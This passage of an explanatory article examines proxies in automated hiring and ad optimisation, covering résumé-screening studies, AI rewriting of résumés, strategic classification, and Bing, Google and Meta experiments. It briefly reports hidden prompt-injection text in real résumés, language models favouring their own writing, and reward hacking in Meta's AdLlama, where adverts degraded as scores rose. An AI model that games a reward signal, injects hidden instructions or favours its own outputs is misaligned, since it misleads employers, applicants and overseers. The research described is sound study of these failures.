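The algorithms' hire rates are estimates because selective labels affect this study too. Many of the algorithms' picks were never interviewed, so Li and colleagues inferred their prospects from similar applicants who were. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted something in the résumés that the data left out. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could see quality that the data missed, the stricter recruiters' picks should have done better in interviews, and they did not.

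These are large gains, but "hired" is itself a proxy, meaning only that the applicant passed the company's later interviews and accepted the offer. The algorithms predicted the interviewers' decisions much better than the recruiters did, which avoids many wasted interviews, but the interviewers may have been wrong. The few available performance ratings offer some reassurance. The applicants recruiters were most likely to pick were, if anything, less likely to earn a top rating, while higher scores from the algorithms tended to go with better ratings. Li and colleagues warn that the rated group is too small and selected for these results to be conclusive.

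Exploration also lowered the hire rate by five points. Li and colleagues found no clear sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months, so they simulated a bigger change, in which Black applicants became steadily stronger until every one of them was worth hiring. The exploring algorithm selected more of them for interviews at first only because its estimates for them were uncertain, and it raised those estimates as they succeeded. The supervised algorithm reached the same estimates much later because it selected so few of them. An employer whose applicants change little from year to year would gain less from exploring.

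### Identical CVs, different scores

A screening tool can also give the same CV different scores for identical jobs. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International opened free trial accounts on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how staff posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then sent the same CV to all ten listings for each role. *Humanless Resources*, which the group published that July, reports that Talenteria scored the legal officer's CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving the technologist 28% in eight cases out of ten. Talenteria also offered automated video interviews, and the same scripted answers for the legal officer job scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

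In a second round, the testers told Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6. Two of the ten identical legal officers scored below 6, but the platform applied the rule inconsistently and left both unsorted, along with a third who had scored 7.

To see how much such inconsistency matters, write a score as X = T + E, where T is the average score that a CV would get over many runs and E is the luck of one run. The *reliability* of the score is the share of its variance across applicants that comes from T. Luck has no connection with how well people work, so only T can carry information about performance, Y. It follows that

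corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability.

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the score's correlation with performance cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.9 limits the correlation to about 0.95, and a reliability of 0.5 limits it to about 0.71, the correlation in the earlier bookkeeping table. These limits apply even if each applicant's average score over repeated screenings would rank everyone perfectly.

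Privacy International's figures allow only a rough estimate of reliability, because reliability also depends on how much the applicants differ from one another. If the luck follows a bell curve, a spread of 1.73 points across ten runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.56. Among very mixed applicants, whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, reliability would be 0.92 and the cap 0.96. Among similar applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.8, reliability would be about 0.5. Luck could therefore decide the order of a shortlist, even if it hardly affects which hopeless applications are rejected.

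Talenteria (2026) replied that some variability is expected, and that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. That is fair, and such inconsistency also limits how well human reviewers' ratings can predict job performance. The company has since moved to a newer language model and lets recruiters override scores. The test covered only two platforms and one person's history per role, so it can't show how common the problem is.

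Consistency is also much easier to achieve than validity. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, only 2.48% of the pairings got different ratings over three runs, and the pymetrics models always produced the same output for the same input. But a score can be consistent without predicting job performance. Some of Privacy International's other results look like failures of validity. When the testers added a requirement for any one of six languages, including English, the legal officer's score on Manatal rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. Both platforms also rated CVs higher when ChatGPT had written them from the job posting, even with a placeholder instead of a degree.

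### When employers share the same errors

If several employers' screening makes the same errors, a good applicant overlooked by one will have more trouble finding another than if the errors were random. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared a sample of the models' ratings with ratings they made themselves. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. More accurate models had more similar errors. Some of that similarity may come from the human ratings, since a mistake by the person rating a résumé would make all 20 models look wrong in the same direction.

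Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants were poor fits, whom screening is meant to reject, but the group also includes the applicants whom all the models underrate.

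Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a game-based screening system. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which was more than independent decisions would produce. One reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them, so one poor performance could hurt an applicant's chances with several employers. In a simulation with realistic choices of where to apply, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. But when pymetrics ran 939 people through 495 of its models, every person was recommended by at least 52.

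Shared errors also make selective labels worse. A rival that hires the bookkeeper whom the first employer ranked 350th will discover that she is good, but if every employer uses a similar screener, they may all reject her and never find out.

The effect on applicants as a group is less clear, since each job goes to one person however many employers agree about who is best. In Kim and colleagues' simulated market, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the favoured ones could choose among several offers. Of the markets that used language models, this one was the worst for employers, because the best applicants were less likely to be hired. Employers did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models shared more errors than randomly selected ones, so higher accuracy can outweigh the loss of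 variety.

### Evidence in the scores' favour

Human judgement, the alternative to automated screening, also has weaknesses. Besides their own results, Li and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and co-authors, which found that firms made worse hires when managers overruled an algorithm's suggestions.

In the largest field experiment, Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and made the decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI got an offer in 9.73% of cases, against 8.70% for the others, a 12% increase. They were also 17% more likely to still be in the job a month after starting. About half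 of the company's recruiters had predicted worse retention, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*.

Most of the 17% reflects the extra offers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, the AI group was only 6% more likely to last the month. An employer that hires more people from the same pool would normally expect slightly worse hires, but here they stayed a little longer. Jabarian and Henkel add in their 2026 version that the hires' productivity did not decline. They suggest that the AI helped by making interviews more consistent. The company had 131 recruiters evaluating applicants, and when many people interview in their own ways, the differences add noise to the results. By the formula above, removing noise raises the interview's maximum possible validity.

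One month's retention is a modest measure of success, and the experiment tested AI only for collecting information, while people did the scoring. After the experiment ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company. The result is still stronger evidence than most screening studies offer, because the assignment was random and the outcomes include what happened after hiring.

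Aka (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, reports two smaller experiments in which some recruiters saw the results of an AI interview and others saw only résumés. Candidates shortlisted with the AI results had a pass rate 17.5 to 20 percentage points higher in a final human interview, where the interviewers did not know which group each candidate came from. The standard errors are large, at 8.5 and 11.8 points, and passing an interview is also only a proxy for job performance. The extra information helped most with junior candidates, whose résumés reveal least. *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reports that employers already favour automated tools for junior roles and for jobs with very many applicants. Much of the burden in Aka's experiments fell on applicants, and 75% of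 those invited to the AI interview did not complete it.

### What the law requires employers to show

In the United States, an employer may have to prove that its screening method relates to the job, but usually only after someone shows that the method affects groups unequally. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, that showing usually starts with the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant suggests adverse impact. The employer must then show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example with a study correlating scores with job performance. An employer whose selection rates are even enough may never have to produce such a study. A 2025 executive order put this kind of liability under scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026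 that the order's effect on enforcement was still unclear, though an executive order cannot repeal the statute.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, but does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance. Bommasani and colleagues point to research that found the law has had limited effect, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them.

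The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their providers to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, state how they measured it, and design for human oversight. A vendor could presumably still report how often its model agrees with recruiters rather than how well it predicts job performance. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date now applies.

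Audits of selection rates can miss even the unfairness they are meant to detect. Across all the pymetrics applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions, which had received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Official guidance for the New York law allows a vendor to pool data from many employers, which can hide such differences.

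Even a careful audit of each job would reveal little about validity, because an impact ratio compares two selection rates and doesn't measure anyone's work. Suppose an employer replaced its screener with a lottery that picks 30% of applicants. Every group's selection rate would be about 30% and every impact ratio would be close to 1, so the audit would look excellent even though the score no longer had anything to do with bookkeeping. A real screener can gradually become more like this lottery. If applicants from every group start using the same chatbot to match their résumés to the posting, selection rates may stay similar across groups while the scores stop distinguishing good bookkeepers from bad ones.

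## What happens when applicants use AI to raise their screening scores?

A chatbot can rewrite a résumé to suit a job posting in seconds, and a program can repeat this many times and keep the highest-scoring version. Few applicants go as far as hiding text in their résumés. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden text in about 1% of nearly 197,000 real résumés. Ordinary rewriting is open to everyone, and whether it harms the employer depends on what else changes along with the score and on whether all applicants gain equally.

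### The employer sets a rule and applicants respond

Computer scientists study this problem under the name *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their recorded features. Contestant sees the rule and can change those features by spending money or effort. Jury wants to judge people correctly by their original features, while Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much. In the paper's example, a school learns that pupils with many books at home do better, so it starts selecting for this. Books are cheap, so parents fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

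In the game, acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will spend any amount of effort below 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose an employer wants to interview bookkeepers whose honest résumés would score above 70 out of 100, and each extra point takes 0.2 units of effort. Every applicant is then willing to add almost 10 points, so a pass mark of 70 admits people whose honest scores are barely above 60. If the employer raises the pass mark to 80, applicants with honest scores above 70 will still reach it and the others won't. This makes the rule accurate again, but applicants with honest scores between 70 and 80 must now rewrite their résumés to get an interview that their honest ones should have earned.

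Raising the pass mark stops working when rewriting becomes cheap enough. If each extra point costs 0.02, anyone with an honest score above zero can afford to reach 100. If half the applicants pay 0.2 a point and half pay 0.02, a pass mark that suits the first group lets in nearly all of the second.

Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule when costs are *separable*, which roughly means that the cost of a change is the value of the new features minus the value of the old ones. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and a wrong estimate of the spammers' costs. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that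 no efficient method can find even a locally optimal rule, one that small changes would not improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are the same, which researchers believe they are not.

An employer could instead keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can infer a good deal about them from the decisions. Applicants may not even need a leak, since many screeners compare the text of a résumé with that of a posting, and anyone can run a similar comparison.

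### Separating gaming from improvement

The game treats every change as gaming, because Jury tries to judge applicants as they were before they changed anything. If a bookkeeper reads the posting and then learns the payroll software it mentions, Jury still tries to judge her as if she hadn't learned it.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model an applicant who divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The employer sees only the features that the effort produces. Before an interview, for example, an applicant could learn material that will help in the job or memorise answers found online. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a scoring rule can make the useful action the applicant's best choice.

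Suppose the employer scores both a résumé and a short online test, and an hour's effort earns these points:

| One hour spent on | Résumé score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the software | 2 | 2 |
| Rewording the résumé | 3 | 0 |
| Memorising test answers | 0 | 3 |

Suppose an hour of learning raises an applicant's résumé and test scores by 2 points each, while an hour of rewording the résumé or memorising for the test raises only that one score, by 3 points. An employer who counts only one score encourages rewording or memorising, but one who adds the two scores makes learning the best use of an hour. If a chatbot raises the return on rewording to 10 points an hour, rewording becomes the best choice under equal weights. Giving the résumé less weight doesn't make learning the best choice again, because applicants can gain the same 2 points on each score in 52 minutes, with 12 minutes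 of rewording and 40 of memorising.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if applicants can do better on the features by replacing useful effort with other effort, no rule that rewards higher features can encourage the useful effort. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the features can encourage it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to applicants who do not fully know the rule or which actions affect which features.

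An employer can build a screening rule that encourages improvement only by knowing which actions make people better at the job. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the improvement a rule encourages as the average quality of people after they respond to the rule, minus their average quality before. If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, it encourages gaming.

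Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours engineers who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing might make people better engineers, in which case the rule encourages improvement. Or skilled engineers might simply contribute more, in which case extra contributions raise an applicant's score without improving their skill. Either explanation would account for past contributors being good engineers, so the company can't tell from the correlation alone which is true. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure, because any general method for doing the first could be used to do the second.

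A score need not use only causes of good work. A payroll certificate doesn't itself make anyone a better bookkeeper, but asking for one still encourages applicants to learn payroll if that is the easiest way to get it. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical version of this case, in which the outcome depends on how hard each change is to make. A chatbot makes it much easier to edit the résumé than to acquire the skill.

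The word "gaming" here reflects the employer's point of view. Miller and colleagues cite an argument that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling a rule used to judge them, whether or not their quality improves. A good bookkeeper who scores badly because of a clumsy résumé may correct the screener's mistake by rewriting the résumé.

### Why the size of the boost matters less than its spread

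Suppose bookkeeping ability has a variance of 1 and the screening score equals ability plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5625. The score then has a standard deviation of √1.5625 = 1.25, and its correlation with ability is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

If AI rewriting adds the same amount to everybody's score, the ranking doesn't change. More people will clear a fixed pass mark, but an employer who interviews the top ten will see the same ten people. If the boost varies for reasons unrelated to ability, such as who pays for a better model, it acts as extra noise. If that noise has a variance of 1, it raises the score's standard deviation to √2.5625, or about 1.60, and lowers the score's correlation with ability to about 0.62.

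The table adds two more cases and shows what an employer can expect from hiring the top scorer among 100 applicants, if everything follows a bell curve.

| Effect of AI on the scores | Correlation with ability | Ability of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| None, or an equal boost for all | 0.80 | 2.01 |
| An uneven boost unrelated to ability | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Ability counts for half as much, and the noise stays | 0.55 | 1.39 |
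| The noise falls to a variance of 0.25 | 0.89 | 2.24 |

The tool in the third row helps weak applicants most, which narrows the gap between them and strong applicants. The tool in the last row removes chance differences in how applicants present themselves, which improves screening. None of these figures depends on the size of the average boost, so employers can't judge the harm to them from a claim that a tool raises match scores by 60%. They would need to know how much the boost varies and who gets it.

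### What rewriting does to a shortlist

*Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It used real résumés and job postings from before ChatGPT, in eight occupations. Three language models with downloadable weights rewrote each résumé ten times in succession, under four prompting strategies. A measure of similarity between résumé and posting stood in for the employer's screener.

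Rewriting résumés with AI made each one look like a better match and made competing résumés more alike. After one rewrite, more than half of the five top-ranked candidates in a pool of 20 had dropped out of the top five. Reshuffling the pool at random would replace three-quarters of the top five on average. As résumés become more alike, their order also depends more on chance.

Pappalardo checked each rewritten sentence against the original résumé and found that between 37% and 74% were unsupported. Replacing or removing this material undid nearly all of the gain in match scores and nearly all of the added similarity between applicants. But more than a third of the original top five were still missing from the shortlist, so catching every invention would not have restored the original ranking.

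An employer can't conclude from the study that every "unsupported" sentence was false or that the ranking got worse. "Unsupported" means absent from the original résumé, so some of those sentences may have been true of the person. A real applicant could have struck out the false ones or confirmed the others. The study also didn't measure how good the candidates were, so it shows only that the ranking changed. If the similarity score was a poor guide to begin with, the employer lost little when the original top five were displaced.

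Applicants can also push much harder than ten rewrites. Erol, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *SYNAPSE*, describe a job-recommendation system with a tool that breeds résumés, much as an evolutionary algorithm breeds designs. It works as follows:

1. A language model makes eight varied versions of the applicant's résumé.
2. The system scores each version against a set of target postings. Seventy per cent of the score is the closeness of the two texts as numerical vectors. A second learned measure of similarity and a language model's comparisons supply 15% each.
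3. The language model rewrites some versions and merges pairs of others, with instructions to keep the strongest structure and keywords of both.
4. The two best versions pass unchanged into the next generation, and the rest compete for places.
5. The process runs for five generations, and drastic rewrites become more likely towards the end.

Across 100 résumés, each targeted at five job postings, the median score gain was 62% and the mean was 68%. A quarter of the résumés gained 92% or more. Erol and colleagues emphasise that the scores rose steadily, but this was almost inevitable because the method always keeps the two best versions.

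The evaluation doesn't show that anything improved besides the score. Erol and colleagues report no check of the rewritten résumés against the originals, and no interviews or offers that resulted from them. The closest evidence comes from the system's other function, ranking job postings for an applicant. In three months of applications from ten people, a combination of the three measures ranked the jobs that had led to interviews or offers higher than text similarity alone did. That is some reason to trust such a score for résumés that people wrote in the usual way, but a weak one for résumés that a search has selected for their high scores. Plain rewriting produced so much unsupported text in Pappalardo's study that a search that keeps the highest-scoring versions needs a factual check at least as much.

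### When only the wording changes

Wording alone can change how applicants are ranked, which may be why Pappalardo's clean-up failed to restore the shortlist. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with known differences in skill and experience. They wrote each candidate's résumé in five forms: plain bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-style polish, and text garbled as if by file conversion. They used an automatic check to discard versions that altered the facts, leaving 505 of the 510.

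Six small open language models then scored each résumé separately. The best, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of the pairs where one candidate was designed to be stronger. But when both résumés in a pair were changed to the same new form, the model's ranking of the two changed 29.6% of the time. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 64.4% and 41.4%. The same change did not affect both scores equally, so the ranking of applicants would probably change even if they all used the same tool in the same way.

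Some of these changes matter little. A fifth of the pairs were designed to be equal, and breaking a tie counted as a change. A changed verdict could also correct an earlier mistake. With simple keyword matching, the verdict changed only 4% to 5% of the time, but this method ranked the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half of the pairs, and Chen and Xiao had deliberately kept many key phrases the same across versions. Verdicts might change less often with larger commercial models.

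Language models also tend to choose their own writing over a person's. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés and had several models each write a new opening summary for them, leaving the rest unchanged. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. The paper defines the bias as the chance that a model picks its own text minus the chance that it picks the human's. With controls for the quality of the writing, the bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. A bias of 82% means that a model picks its own summary about 91 times in 100.

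Preferences between models were less regular. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to LLaMA 3.3-70B's and mildly preferred them to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o and LLaMA showed no consistent preference for their own summaries over other models'. With those two screeners, applicants may benefit more from using a capable model than from guessing which one the employer uses.

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the employer's screening model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own, with some of the largest gaps in sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore where a text came from, or combining its votes with those of smaller models, reduced its bias toward its own writing by 17% to 63%.

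These numbers probably overstate the effect in a real screening system. The models saw only the two summaries, without the work history or a job posting, so they had little except style to judge by. The direction of the effect is better supported, since the two platforms that Privacy International tested scored whole documents and also favoured AI-written CVs.

### Cover letters that stopped separating good workers from bad

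These experiments show changes in scores and rankings but involve no workers. Evidence from real hiring comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short projects, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Economists would call a tailored proposal a *signal*. Writing one takes effort, and if more able workers find that effort easier or more worthwhile, employers can infer ability from the proposal even when its text contains nothing of substance.

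Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to rate, from 0 to 18, how closely proposals engaged with the job post. Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the post and writing, but those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired.

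By the spring of 2024, the average rating had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, while the value of a more tailored proposal had fallen to about $15. Tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job successfully. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had tended to take less time.

To estimate the effect of losing written signals, Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to data from before ChatGPT and simulated the same market without them. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because able workers tend to have higher costs and could not compete on price. Workers bore most of the loss, while employers ended up very slightly better off because they paid less for weaker workers. These results depend on a model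 that infers ability from workers' bids and effort, and the simulation removes the signal completely, whereas the real signal had only weakened.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same platform after it launched the writing tool in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the paper compares workers with and without access. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most, as in the third row of the table of correlations above. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell the two kinds apart, so workers who still wrote every letter themselves lost part of the benefit of tailoring.

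Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which reflect past jobs on the platform and are harder to fake. The correlation between these scores and employers' replies rose by 22%. This shift may protect employers at the expense of newcomers, who have no past jobs on the platform. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, though they had only about five months of data after the launch and call this result preliminary. It suggests that a proxy can lose much of its value without great harm to employers if they have a sound substitute. Reputation scores aren't available to employers who see only résumés from strangers.

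An earlier experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), seems to point the other way. In June and July 2021, the researchers randomly offered half of 480,948 new jobseekers on a large online labour market a tool that corrected spelling, grammar and style. Those offered it were 8% more likely to be hired (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%), and the wages of those hired were 8.4% higher. Employers' private ratings of the two groups were nearly identical, averaging 8.84 out of 10 for workers offered the tool and 8.835 for the others. If clean writing had been a signal of ability, employers should have been disappointed with the extra workers.

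van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that better writing helped employers see what applicants could do. That corresponds to the last row of the earlier table, where a tool removes noise. The small difference in ratings is reassuring but not decisive, because most of the workers with the tool would have found work anyway. By the researchers' own calculation, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.2 standard deviations in the quality of the extra hires, so it could have missed a smaller one. It also did not measure how many other applicants lost the jobs that the helped ones won.

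The two sets of findings are consistent because the tools did different things. The 2021 tool corrected text that the jobseeker had written, without using information about any particular job. The 2023 tool used the job post to write the letter. Galdin and Silbert found that employers before ChatGPT would pay for tailoring, but not measurably for generic qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. The 2021 tool therefore improved qualities that carried little of the signal, while the 2023 tool imitated the effort that carried most of it. A chatbot can correct a résumé or tailor it to a job, depending on what the applicant asks for.

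### When an agent represents the applicant

Applicants may soon send an AI agent to argue their case. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) tested a simple form of this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, using 200 real job postings and a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé constructed for each. In ordinary screening, a model reads both the posting and the résumé and decides in one call. In two-agent screening, an employer's agent sees only the posting and asks questions, and an applicant's agent sees only the résumé and answers from it. Both agents revise their assessments as they exchange messages, and fixed rules turn those assessments into a pass or a fail.

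| | GPT-5.5, one call | GPT-5.5, two agents | Opus 4.7, one call | Opus 4.7, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 applications passed | 33.3% | 39.3% | 34.0% | 35.5% |
| Borderline applications passed, over three runs | 4.5% | 26.2% | 6.5% | 16.1% |

Two-agent screening did more than lower the pass mark. It also rejected some strong applications that the single call had passed, six with GPT-5.5 and ten with Opus 4.7. For GPT-5.5, Gao and Jiang lowered the single call's pass mark until both procedures passed equal numbers of borderline applications. At that mark, 43 applications passed all three single-call runs and 36 passed all three two-agent runs, but only 24 passed all six. Some of the new passes were also not repeated when the screening was rerun. Across the two models, 20 applications had passed consistently only under two-agent screening, and 11 of them passed all three runs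 in a fresh set. Of the 36 that had passed consistently under both procedures, 34 did so again.

The study can't show whether the extra borderline applicants deserved their places, because the résumés didn't belong to real people whose work could be judged. The two procedures also differed in several ways, including their decision rules and the amount of computation, so advocacy itself may account for little of the gain. The researchers wrote the instructions for both agents, including one that held the applicant's agent to evidence in the résumé, but an applicant who supplies the agent can change that instruction.

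## What is lost when adverts and feeds are optimised for clicks, sales or engagement?

Advertising systems and feeds get their data much faster than employers do, but clicks, sales and viewing time are still proxies, and raising them can do harm. If the harm falls on the company doing the optimising, the company will eventually see it in its accounts. It may have little reason to look for harm to users, buyers or people who never saw the advert.

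### Worse search results, higher revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test in which a bug gave some users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by those standards.

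People who didn't find an answer searched again. The adverts also looked more relevant beside the bad results, so people clicked on them more.

To find a better measure, the Bing team split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a spell of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a low number may mean that people found the answer quickly or that they gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often, and the team made it a key part of how Bing judges experiments. Suppose someone has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, and after a bad change has nine sessions with an average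 of 2.5 queries in each. Total queries rise from 20 to 22.5, while the number of sessions falls by a tenth.

Nobody measured the bug's long-term harm. Kohavi and colleagues argue by analogy with a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* likewise predicts that degraded search results would eventually drive users away. The prediction is reasonable because people can switch search engines in seconds, but neither paper estimates how many would leave. Microsoft itself would have suffered at least part of the harm, by losing customers.

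### Users who learn to ignore adverts

Showing more adverts beside search results tends to bring in more money in a short A/B test. But when Google measured the effects over several months, it found that users who kept seeing poor adverts became less likely to click on any, which its researchers call *ads blindness*. Users who saw good adverts became more likely to click.

The difficulty is that this learning is small compared with the immediate effect of changing the adverts, which itself drifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they separated the two:

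1. One group of users, identified by browser cookies, sees the usual adverts, and another sees the new version. This typically lasts about three months.
2. Both groups then see the same adverts. If one group still clicks less, the page can't be the reason, so the difference must come from what its members experienced earlier.

This gives an answer only at the end. To track the learning as it happens, the researchers added a third group of different people each day, who also see the new version. The second and third groups see the same adverts each day, but only the second has been seeing them for weeks, so the difference between the groups measures how much the second has learned so far.

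In ten experiments with the number and ranking of adverts, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. A short test can therefore mislead. Suppose extra adverts raise clicks by 6% at once, while users' willingness to click drifts towards a level 8% lower, covering half the remaining distance every 30 days. After two weeks, clicks are still up by 3.7%. The gain disappears after about 53 days, and clicks eventually settle 2.5% below where they started.

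Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that users' attitudes depended mainly on quality, meaning how relevant the earlier adverts were and how good the pages behind them were. Google changed its advert auction in 2011 to account for these effects. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They don't give revenue figures, and this is a company describing its own success. But Google is unlikely to have made such a large cut unless it believed the measurements.

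Google had a strong motive to run these studies because it stood to lose clicks itself. The team also used the results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures. The experiments compared groups of users, so they could not measure effects on advertisers or other websites, as Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge.

### Advert text trained on clicks

Meta has since trained a language model directly on click data. Its Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advert that a business has written, and the business chooses among them. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe a version called AdLlama in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They collected about 7 million pairs of past adverts that were identical except for the main text, and trained a reward model to predict which text had the higher click rate. They then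 trained a small language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, to write text that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model was only slightly better than guessing. On pairs it had not seen, it picked the more-clicked text about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When training against it went on too long, its scores kept rising while the adverts became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues say this was probably reward hacking. They used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a version from before the text got worse.

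In a ten-week live test in early 2024, 34,849 advertisers in the United States used either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated a curated set of adverts. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which suggests that they liked its suggestions. Optimising a weak proxy therefore raised the quantity it was meant to predict, at least when people stopped the training in time.

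But clicks are also a proxy, as Jiang and colleagues note, for purchases and other conversions, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but report no sales figures. Suppose 1,000 clicks used to bring 20 purchases, and the new text adds 67 clicks from people who are only curious. The advertiser still makes 20 sales. An advertiser who tracks sales would notice this, but the published test would still count as a success.

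The study also did not measure whether the new text was accurate or whether users were happier with what they saw. A person at the business had to approve each variation, which provides some check, but that person also wants clicks. Ads blindness would be especially hard to detect because Jiang and colleagues randomised advertisers, so the same user could see adverts from both groups. If catchier text made users warier of all adverts, the click rate would fall in both groups and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

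### Competing for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examine whether such training makes a model less honest. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source text.

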